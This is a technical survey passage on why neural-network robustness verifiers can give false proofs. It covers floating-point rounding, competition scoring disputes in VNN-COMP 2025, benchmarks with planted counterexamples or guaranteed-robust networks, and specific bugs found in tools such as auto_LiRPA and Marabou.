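The error bound is the factor times the sum of the absolute products, which can be much larger than the result. Suppose each of the 4,096 products has size 0.1, about half of them are negative, and the exact total is 0.05. The absolute products add up to 409.6, so the 32-bit bound allows an error of 0.1, which is too large to determine the sign of the total.

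In bfloat16, a format common in machine learning, the formula no longer applies at this width. Murray uses a version that is valid for any $n$, with the factor $(1+u)^n-1$, but here that factor is about 8.6 million. Actual errors can also be large. A program that adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16, one after another, gets stuck at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

Hardware often multiplies bfloat16 numbers but adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic. The product of two bfloat16 numbers normally fits in the 32-bit format without rounding, so the factor for the sum is again about 0.00024. Storing the result in bfloat16 adds one more rounding. The worst case is also far from typical, since it requires nearly all the rounding errors to be in the same direction. If they behave like independent random errors, the total grows roughly with $\sqrt n$, which gives a factor of about 0.000004 in 32-bit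 arithmetic. That estimate is reasonable for ordinary inputs, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

### Inputs that contradict a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether errors this small can invalidate a verifier's results for a trained, fixed network. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimiser running in 64-bit arithmetic, on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of MNIST images as robust at radius 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255.

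The search had three steps:

1. Take a test image that the verifier has proved robust, and dim it until the verifier only just proves the property. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the box around the dimmed image where the margin is smallest.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the box, and keep those that lower the margin in the running network. Stop if the running network changes its prediction.

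Jia and Rinard applied this to 32 images from each dataset, using five PyTorch methods for computing the convolutional layers. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Convolution method | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
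| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors, and it failed most often. All five methods compute the same function in exact arithmetic, so a real-number proof applies equally to all of them.

Many unsuccessful searches ended because the verifier timed out before locating the smallest margin closely enough. The search found a counterexample in all 35 cases where the running network's margin at the input from step 2 was below 0.00000083. In 18 of these, the running network misclassified the input before any random changes.

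The result of 82 in 320 refutes the verifier's claim, which covered every input in the box. It is not an error rate for ordinary images, because the search tuned each image until the property barely held. A camera that records 256 brightness levels could not produce such finely adjusted images.

Looser verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding error. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on the same MNIST images, and it verified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed versions. Its bounds were too loose to prove a property that holds by such a thin margin. A complete verifier lacks this protection, so wrong verdicts are most likely near the exact robustness radius, where the true margin falls to zero.

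Murray tested whether a loose method is safe in general, using a certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so any rounding had to come from the running network. The certifier computes an upper bound $L$ on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. It certifies an image as robust when the margin there exceeds $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius in straight-line distance. Since $L$ has to hold for all inputs, it is usually much larger than necessary near any given image.

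Even so, the search found false certificates for all three networks tested, with 30 counterexamples for each. The counterexamples appeared only at tiny radii, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic. When the same networks ran in float16, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. Murray then searched around every certified test image, at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, for ordinary 8-bit images that the running network classified differently, and found none on the normally trained networks.

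For normally trained 32-bit networks of this size, rounding therefore seems unlikely to falsify many certificates on ordinary images. This evidence comes from failed attacks on three small networks, so it is not a guarantee. The much larger radii in float16 also suggest that the result may not hold for large models, which usually run in lower-precision formats.

### Soundness for the formula and soundness in deployment

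*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the output of the exact, real-number network. A practically sound verifier computes bounds that contain every output the deployed network can produce, including those that result from adding numbers in a different order. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

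A verifier's bounds can contain the exact value of a sum but not the value the deployed network computes. Suppose the verifier adds $(1+1)+2^{24}$ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Every step is exact, so both bounds equal the exact sum, $2^{24}+2$. If the deployed network adds $(2^{24}+1)+1$ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is $2^{24}$, which lies outside the verifier's bounds.

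Some verifiers widen each intermediate bound by a small allowance for rounding. The paper shows that this can fail too, because the allowance is based on the order in which the verifier adds numbers, and a different order can lose more precision. An attacker who chooses the weights can exploit this difference, and all ten verifier set-ups in the study wrongly accepted networks built to do so.

If the order of addition that gives the smallest result were known, a verifier could use it for its lower bound. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find that order, and the paper conjectures that finding it is NP-hard. A verifier can avoid this search by using the bound from earlier in this section, which covers every order. This bound is looser, and it applies only if the network computes each unit as a plain sum of products. The Winograd method does not, so it needs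 a separate analysis.

### Two sets of competition results

Disagreements between machines are also why VNN-COMP 2025 has two sets of results, one under the exact rule and one with a small tolerance. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants on the organisers' behalf that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not found this problem in earlier competitions.

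Allowing the tolerance changed the ranking only by moving nnenum ahead of NNV into fifth place, but the number of main-track verdicts scored as incorrect rose from 62 to 495.

| Tool | Incorrect, exact rule | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Most of the increase comes from the sampling tool SobolBox. The combined count for the other four tools rose from 7 to 58. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool was the same under both rules, so the whole difference comes from "verified" verdicts that lost credit.

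Neither column gives the true number of false proofs. The exact rule can let a false proof stand if rounding error on the organisers' machine makes the counterexample fall just short of a violation. The tolerance can penalise a correct proof because it also accepts as a counterexample an input that comes within a millionth of a violation without reaching one.

An auditor who reruns a counterexample faces the same problem and needs to decide which network the claim is about. If the claim is about the deployed system, the auditor should rerun the counterexample on the deployed hardware and software. If it is about the real-number network, the auditor can calculate the margin in exact arithmetic, as Murray did for every reported counterexample.

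### Outward rounding and a fixed order

Outward rounding keeps the verifier's own rounding errors from producing a false proof about the real-number network. It is hard to do on graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers depend on. Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch does not let a program choose the rounding direction. PyRAT, which uses PyTorch to run on graphics processors, therefore guarantees correct rounding only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

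They tested several tools on nine instances of SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. They limited each run to five minutes and switched off adversarial attacks to test the proof methods alone. PyRAT settled one of the nine instances with outward rounding on the CPU, but gave two false "verified" verdicts on the GPU. α,β-CROWN gave two false verdicts on the CPU and one on the GPU, although it had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where it also used attacks and an optimiser. JET, a new tool by Tsao and Talbot that rounds outward on GPUs, gave no false verdicts but settled only two instances.

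Rounding is a plausible cause of the false verdicts. In these networks, a counterexample must make one output exactly zero, so even a tiny error in a bound can exclude it. But the test was very small, and it did not separate rounding from other possible faults.

*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds contain the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same precision as that network, and rounds outward at every step. The operator then has to keep that order fixed, which may mean giving up faster methods. A new library version, a different processor or another batch size could invalidate the verifier's proof. The verifier also needs to know the order, but ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record it.

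Verifying the program code is one way to supply the missing detail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of the cases and incorrect on 3%, or about one wrong answer for every four right ones. Giving them explicit code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent did not visibly improve the results. These tools address the right problem, but they currently leave most cases undecided and are wrong too often to serve as a final check.

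### Safety margins with a calculated size

A simpler approach is to prove slightly more than necessary. An engineer might verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, or accept a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds a small threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that neither precaution gives a guarantee without a proof that the allowance is large enough. A fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 1,000 changes no prediction in exact arithmetic but makes both the margins and the rounding errors about 1,000 times larger.

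Murray calculates the allowance from the network itself. Let $D_\ell$ be a limit on the rounding error in the outputs of layer $\ell$. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds new errors of its own:

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,\qquad D_0=0$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ limits the amplification and $\beta_\ell$ the new error, which grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. These limits lead to an error bound $E_0$ on the margin at the image itself and a bound $E_\varepsilon$ that holds throughout the region. The certifier then requires

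$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_0-E_\varepsilon>0$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the margin calculated from the running network's outputs. Both error terms are necessary because the argument moves from the running network to the real-number one at the image, and back again at every other point in the region.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified on six 32-bit networks. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the error bounds.

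| Network | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bounds | With bounds and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The rounding bounds remove few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where they remove more than half. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the certifier's allowance for input changes grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, and their length as vectors is 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the characters, so rounding takes up a larger share of the margin. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class network has the same hidden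 layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

The method certified nothing in float16. These networks have only 5 to 12 hidden layers, and the limit on rounding error can grow quickly with depth. For example, if every layer doubles the incoming error and adds a millionth, the limit is about 0.001 after 10 layers and more than 1,000 after 30. Real errors would usually be far smaller, but the certifier has to use the limit, so it leaves more cases undecided.

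Murray also tested ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding in both the network and its own calculations. ERAN's 32-bit analysis on graphics processors lost even more coverage, certifying almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Accounting for rounding can therefore prevent silent failures but visibly reduce coverage.

### Exact, integer and quantised networks

Exact arithmetic removes rounding error from the verifier but not from the network it certifies. Murray found that a certifier using exact fractions throughout still issued false certificates for this reason. Jia and Rinard add that exact optimisers may be too slow for problems of this size, and that they knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic.

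With integer arithmetic, the verifier can calculate exactly what the hardware calculates, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. For a sum of 4,096 products, bfloat16 gave no useful bound on the rounding error, but 8-bit integers with a 32-bit total give an exact result. Each product is at most 16,384 in size, so the total is at most about 67 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2.1 billion.

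Jia and Rinard describe a similar method for floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the hardware's error is at most $E$ and $s_0s_1>2E$, the computed result is within $s_0s_1/2$ of the exact sum, so rounding it to the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ removes the error. The bound $E$ can be very loose, but a larger $E$ requires coarser steps for the weights or activations.

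Restricting weights and activations to a small set of values in this way is called quantisation. It changes the network much more than ordinary rounding. With steps of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.126 becomes 0.13. A proof about the original network therefore does not carry over, and the verifier has to work on the quantised version. The quantised network can be harder to bound because the function that rounds each activation has many steps, while a ReLU has only two linear pieces.

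Jia and Rinard point to verifiers that are both sound and complete for binarised networks, an extreme form of quantised network in which weights and activations take only two values. They also note that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones. Many networks described as 8-bit still use floating-point numbers to rescale results between layers. The operator has to replace those steps with integer arithmetic, or the verifier has to bound their rounding errors too.

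## Programming faults and the test networks that exposed them

A bug in a verifier can produce false proofs that have nothing to do with rounding. For example, Marabou got a perfect score on the vision transformers in the 2023 competition. No other tool contradicted its results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

The usual checks on a verifier can all fail on hard cases, where attacks find no counterexample, other verifiers run out of time, and nobody knows the right answer. Even a second "verified" verdict is weaker evidence than it seems if the two tools share code. Suppose each tool's "verified" verdicts are wrong 2% of the time. Both tools are wrong together in one case in 2,500 if their errors are independent, but in at least one case in 100 if half of each tool's errors come from a shared library.

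Test cases with known answers avoid this problem. A tester can plant a counterexample in the input region, so that any "verified" result is wrong, or design a network that is robust by construction, so that any "violated" result is wrong.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built each network in SoundnessBench in four steps:

1. Draw 20 random inputs, give each one of two class labels at random, and put a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around each, with no overlaps.
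2. In 10 of the boxes, choose a point to misclassify. Each of its coordinates lies at least 98% of the way from the centre to the edge, so the point is close to a corner.
3. Train the network to misclassify the chosen points and to classify correctly whatever inputs a gradient attack finds in any of the 20 boxes.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, and keep only the planted boxes where the attacks still find nothing.

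The other 10 boxes are regular cases with no planted point. They keep developers from assuming that every instance is violated.

The two training goals conflict, since one creates errors and the other removes them. Training therefore stops pushing a planted point once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the error easier to find. In a trial on four network settings, the average number of planted points that stayed hidden ranged from 5.8 to 10 out of 10 with this cap, and was at most 1.2 without it. Training also reuses the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds. When it used only the latest ones, no planted point stayed hidden.

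Of the 260 planted points, 206 survived the final attacks. The 26 networks cover nine designs: fully connected networks of two depths, convolutional networks with one, two or three convolutional layers, networks with average pooling, networks with the smooth functions tanh or sigmoid instead of ReLU, and small vision transformers. The networks are small mainly in their number of inputs, which is 10, 25 or 75. Judging by their layer widths, the two fully connected designs have about 2.1 and 3.1 million parameters.

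### False proofs by tool and design

The team tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per case. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT once splitting on the units ("activation splitting") and once splitting on the inputs, and they tested both the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. The table shows the number of false "verified" verdicts, calculated from the published percentages.

| Network design | Planted cases | α,β-CROWN, activation / input splitting | NeuralSAT, activation / input splitting | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
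|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 31 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One to three convolutional layers | 106 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 | unsupported | unsupported |

The percentages for single networks can mislead because some are based on very few cases. On one average-pooling network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have a false-proof rate of 100% with both kinds of splitting, but that network has only one planted case. On another, which has nine cases, each tool gave nine false proofs with activation splitting, while input splitting gave six for α,β-CROWN and three for NeuralSAT. A third network has ten cases and produced no false proofs. On the fourth, the attacks found every planted point,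 so its row shows zeros only because there were no cases left to count.

Marabou 2023's false proofs are more concentrated in particular networks. It wrongly verified all ten cases on one tanh network and none of the eight on the other. It also wrongly verified nine of ten cases on one vision transformer and all ten on the other, which is consistent with its perfect score in the competition.

A count of zero false proofs also needs careful interpretation. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the 186 cases it supports, but it found no counterexamples either, so it left all of them undecided. A program that returned no answer within 100 seconds on any case would have the same record. α,β-CROWN likewise decided none of the 20 transformer cases.

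### How a fault can look like better coverage

The regular cases show how the tools' coverage changes with the design. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, this table gives the results with activation splitting.

| Network design | Regular cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer | 40 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 convolutional layers | 40 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
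| 3 convolutional layers | 40 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Average pooling | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 20 | unsupported |

Adding convolutional layers cut the number of cases α,β-CROWN verified from 18 to 7. Some of this drop could be due to the networks rather than the verifier, because nobody has proved that the regular cases are robust. Attacks found no counterexamples in them, but they also found none in the planted cases. Either way, fewer verdicts on deeper networks mean fewer chances to find contradictions between tools.

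In the last three rows, the tools with the most proofs also gave false proofs on the same designs. Without the planted cases, a reader would have concluded that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were far better than the other tools at verifying networks with average pooling, and that Marabou 2023 could verify vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues mark these results as probably unsound. An auditor should be suspicious when one tool proves most cases of a kind that every other tool leaves undecided.

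### The average-pooling fault

An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the pixels inside it with their mean. The window's width is the kernel size, and the distance it moves at each step is the stride. Designers often make the two equal so that the windows do not overlap. auto_LiRPA, the bound-computing library used by both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated them as always equal and gave no warning when they differed.

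An invented example shows how this kind of mistake leads to a false proof. Four pixels in a row have values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each can change by up to 0.1. The network averages two pixels at a time and moves the window one pixel at each step, so the second output is the mean of the second and third pixels, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier that assumes a stride of two averages the third and fourth pixels instead and computes a range of 0.7 to 0.9. If the property requires the second output to exceed 0.65, the verifier reports a proof, although the property fails for every input in the region.

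On the network with nine planted cases, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs for all nine because the error was in code they share. The two tools later placed first and second in the 2025 competition, so an auditor who wanted to check one verifier's results with another might well have picked this pair. The developers of auto_LiRPA used the test cases to fix the fault, and both verifiers now include the fix.

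Some verifiers also share other components. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the commercial optimiser Gurobi, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. A fault in one of these products could affect several verifiers whose own code is unrelated.

### The Marabou fault

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is less clear. Its developers suspect its connection to the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic constraints, but nobody has found the specific error. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, and it no longer supports vision transformers.

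A verifier that uses an outside solver can make mistakes when it translates the network into the solver's constraints, chooses numerical tolerances or interprets the solver's answer. For example, a solver may time out and report that it has found no solution. If the verifier treats this as proof that no solution exists, it will return "verified" without proof. It is unknown whether Marabou made this mistake.

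### How large a fault must be before it shows

Zhou and colleagues measured how sensitive SoundnessBench is by adding faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both with input splitting, and running them on four networks with 36 planted cases. One fault shrank the input box and all the ranges inside the network towards their values at the centre. No false proof appeared until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool.

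This threshold is surprisingly high, because the planted points lie within 2% of the edge of the box and shrinking it by 3% already leaves them out. At reductions from 3% to at least 26%, the verifiers searched the wrong region but gave no false proofs, presumably because their bounds were still too loose to prove anything before the time limit. Loose bounds can therefore hide a fault that could cause false proofs on an easier network, where the verifier finishes its proofs.

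The other fault randomly discarded a share $\beta$ of the new cases created by each split, without bounding them. The first false proof appeared when $\beta$ was between 38% and 45%. A simple calculation suggests why it took so much. If the bounds never settle a case, each split leaves on average

$$2(1-\beta)$$

cases to examine. The list keeps growing until $\beta$ reaches 50%, and the verifier can return "verified" only when the list is empty. The observed thresholds are a little lower, as one would expect if the bounds settle some of the cases. A verifier that lost one case in five would have passed this test while skipping large parts of the input region.

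Passing SoundnessBench rules out gross faults in a verifier on the network designs the benchmark covers, but smaller faults can go unnoticed. A later section gives the statistical argument needed to turn a pass into a numerical limit on the error rate.

### Known answers in the 2025 competition

The 2025 competition included two benchmarks with known answers, SAT ReLU and a version of SoundnessBench whose 50 instances all have counterexamples. A dash means that Kaulen and colleagues list no result.

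| Tool | SoundnessBench: violated / false "verified" / undecided | SAT ReLU: true properties proved, of 50 | SAT ReLU: counterexamples found, of 50 | SAT ReLU: wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 0 / 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 / 12 / 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 / 18 / 32 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | — | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| nnenum | — | 9 | 35 | 0 |
| NNV | — | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| SobolBox | — | 0 | 10 | 33 |

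Every "verified" verdict on SoundnessBench is wrong. Yet under the exact rule for counterexamples, NeuralSAT earned 120 points for its 12 false proofs and CORA earned 180 for its 18. With the small tolerance, their scores on the benchmark fell to −1,500 and −2,700. α,β-CROWN had submitted a counterexample for each instance, but these apparently fell just short of an exact violation on the organisers' machine.

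The organisers could have avoided this by scoring against the known answers, which Kaulen and colleagues say they will consider for future competitions. They could also have run the planted points through the networks. In the original design, networks are trained to give the wrong class a lead of 0.01 at these points, ten thousand times the tolerance. If the competition's planted points have a lead of roughly that size, this check would have confirmed that counterexamples exist under either rule.

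The results do not show whether rounding or a programming fault caused these 30 false proofs. α,β-CROWN's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks because its developers proposed the benchmark. Since this version has no regular cases, an entrant could also know in advance that "verified" was always the wrong answer.

SAT ReLU contains 50 true properties and 50 false ones, so a program that always printed "verified" would score −7,000 on it. Its author generated random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. He translated them into networks with one hidden layer, using much the same construction as the proof that verification is NP-complete.

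NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly but gave false proofs on another benchmark with known answers. SAT ReLU has no convolution, pooling or attention, and its counterexamples are often easy to find: five of the seven tools found at least 35 of the 50. If an attack finds the counterexample first, the code that produces proofs is not tested on that instance. This would explain why α,β-CROWN gave false verdicts on a few of these instances when researchers switched off its attacks in the experiment described in the previous section.

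### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach in VeriStress-GT, a program they released in May 2026. It generates networks that have to be robust, together with settings that make the proof harder without changing the answer. It uses nine constructions, two of which earlier sections covered: the paired ReLUs and, in part, the polynomial networks. The others work as follows:

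- **Exclusive pairs.** Two ReLUs receive $s+\gamma$ and $-s+\gamma$. These inputs add up to $2\gamma$, so the larger is always at least $\gamma$. A relaxation that treats the ReLUs separately allows both to be zero. The score of the correct class is the smallest value that any pair produces, and the other scores are zero.
- **Exact radius.** An optimiser finds the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, and the box is slightly smaller than that.
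- **Input corners.** The competing scores are convex functions, which reach their maximum over a box at one of its corners. The program evaluates every corner and sets the constants so that the correct class still wins.
- **Constant on the box.** The first layers compute $t+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ for each input, which equals $t$ whenever $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$. If the box lies inside these limits, the rest of the network receives a constant, however large it is.
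- **Contracting layers.** Each convolutional block shrinks the effect of an input change by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, ten blocks leave 35% of the original effect, and the starting margin is larger than what remains.
- **Attention.** In the softmax version, a formula limits how far the attention output can move within the box. In the simpler linear version, one token dominates each row of weights, which also limits the movement. In both versions the starting margin is larger than any change this movement can cause.

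Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances and ran five verifiers on them with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many each tool proved.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
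| Paired ReLUs | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Contracting layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Published total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 102 |

nnenum's column adds up to 105, three more than the published total, and the paper does not explain the difference.

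The tools rank differently depending on how the test instances were constructed. NeuralSAT proved the most instances close to the exact radius but fewer than half of the exclusive pairs, while PyRAT proved all of those pairs. The totals also depend on the mix of instances. Every tool proved all 50 instances with contracting layers, and excluding them lowers the share of instances proved from 86% to 82% for α,β-CROWN and from 45% to 30% for nnenum.

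Most of the undecided results came from errors and unsupported networks rather than from hard mathematics. Across the five tools, these account for 186 results, compared with 166 for timeouts and "unknown" answers. Network size alone did little harm. In the constant-on-the-box instances, up to 50 wide layers followed the constant, yet four tools proved all five instances in about four to six seconds on average.

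Similarly, on the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved four of five cases within 300 seconds when the highest power of the inputs was 18, but only two when it was 22. It still proved every case in under ten seconds when the number of inputs increased from 50 to 300 instead, or the number of hidden units from 50 to 500.

### False violations near the exact radius

All 225 instances are labelled "robust", but the tools returned eight "violated" verdicts, five from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerances. Several tools erred when the box had 99.9% of the exact radius. At that size the smallest margin is close to zero, so a solver that accepts tiny errors can mistake a near miss for a counterexample.

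However, some labels are more certain than others. The exact radius is computed by an optimiser with its own tolerance, so a label at 99.99% of that radius is only as reliable as the optimiser is accurate. The labels for the 22 polynomial networks come from a numerical search from 50 random starts, which, like a failed attack, is not a proof. α,β-CROWN has since proved 16 of these cases, but no tool has proved the other six. The labels for the remaining constructions follow from mathematical arguments that don't depend on any program's output.

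Robust instances can expose false violations like these, but they cannot reveal false proofs, because "verified" is always the right answer.

### A fault in handling "or"

Troxell and colleagues made a separate set of instances with boxes slightly larger than the exact radius, so that each had to contain a counterexample. One popular open-source verifier returned "verified" on some of them, which exposed a fault that produces false proofs. The paper doesn't name the tool because of anonymous review rules.

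The fault was in how the verifier's preliminary routine combined several conditions. In a network with five classes, a counterexample exists if any of the four wrong classes can match the correct one's score. The routine used an optimiser to check the four possibilities one at a time but kept only the last result. If the second class could overtake the correct one and the last could not, the routine reported no counterexample. The developers approved a fix that returns "violated" as soon as one check finds a counterexample, and "verified" only if every check rules one out.

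The order of the checks decides whether this fault shows. Suppose exactly one of $k$ wrong classes can overtake the correct one, and its place in the order is random. The routine then gives a false proof with probability

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

unless an attack finds the counterexample first. This is 75% with five classes and 99% with 100. With two classes it is zero, because there is only one check. SoundnessBench could not have exposed this fault, since all 26 of its original networks have two classes. Nor could the 225 robust instances, where every check correctly rules out a counterexample and the last result is as good as any other.

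The condition that triggers the fault is very common. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition's file format expresses robustness as this kind of "or" over the wrong classes. A benchmark can test many layer types and still miss a fault in the few lines of code that combine the answers.

### The Difficulty Profile

A timeout does not show why a verifier failed. Troxell and colleagues therefore describe each instance by five numbers that do not depend on a particular verifier, which they call its Difficulty Profile. The last column gives their values for the example from the first section, $m=0.2+\mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, with $s$ sampled evenly between −1 and 1.

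| Component | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin, $\hat m$ | How close the property comes to failing | 0.2 |
| Relative interval gap | How much interval bounds lose compared with $\hat m$ | 5 |
| Unstable fraction | The share of units that can switch on or off | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different slopes found by sampling | 0.69 |
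| Effective gradient dimension | How many inputs the margin responds to at once | 0.25 |

If $L$ is the interval bound, the relative gap is $(\hat m-L)/|\hat m|$. The example has $L=-0.8$, which gives 1/0.2 = 5. For a slope with entries $g_j$, the effective dimension is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j|g_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

averaged over the samples. It equals $r$ if the margin responds equally to $r$ inputs. In the example the margin changes only when $s$ is between −0.5 and 0, a quarter of the range, so the average is 0.25. (The published formulas add a small constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

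The profile distinguishes causes of difficulty that would all show up as timeouts. The input-corner instances have almost no local complexity, but verifiers slow down on them as the interval gap grows, so a tighter relaxation should help. Exclusive pairs combine a large gap with many unstable units and sensitivity to many inputs, which makes them a better test of how a verifier chooses its splits. On oval21, an older benchmark of image classifiers, seven consecutive instances that at most two tools could prove all had an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on the MNIST comparison benchmark.

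The profile is a diagnostic aid, but sampling can miss the smallest margin or some of the slopes. The team tried many candidate measures and dropped most of them, typically because they correlated weakly with run times or timeouts. They dropped the parameter count, for example, because it did not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. The five remaining measures may therefore look more predictive on these instances than they would on new ones. The profile also does not indicate the risk of false proofs, because it describes the instance and not the verifier's code.

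### Size, variety and the chance of a fault

The faults found so far are associated with particular network features much more than with size. In SoundnessBench, 137 of the 206 planted cases use fully connected or plain convolutional networks, some with about 3.1 million parameters, and no tool gave a false proof on any of them. All the false proofs were on vision transformers or networks with average pooling or tanh. Developers have tested ordinary layers for years, but less common layers and unusual settings may rely on code that nobody has checked.

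Supporting more layer types and settings multiplies the combinations to test. With ten layer types and four settings each, covering every setting once takes 40 tests, while covering every pair of settings from two different layer types takes 720. The average-pooling fault needed only one unusual setting, but the "or" fault needed three conditions at once: more than one wrong class, a counterexample for a class other than the last, and a particular preliminary routine switched on.

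| Source of faults | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Operator settings | More layer types and more options for each |
| Connection to a solver | New kinds of constraint, such as products in attention; larger problems that push the solver to its limits |
| Output conditions | More classes and more complicated properties |
| Model conversion | New layer types and file formats |
| Shared libraries | More verifiers that depend on the same code |

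A verifier reads the network from a file and converts it into its own version. If the two versions differ, the proof is about the wrong network. None of the false proofs described here has been traced to conversion, but Kaulen and colleagues found a possible sign of conversion errors: some tools' counterexample files gave network outputs that differed from those of the standard program for running network files. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them from the inputs. This protects against a false "violated" verdict, but a "verified" verdict supplies no input to recalculate. An auditor can run both versions on many inputs and compare the results.

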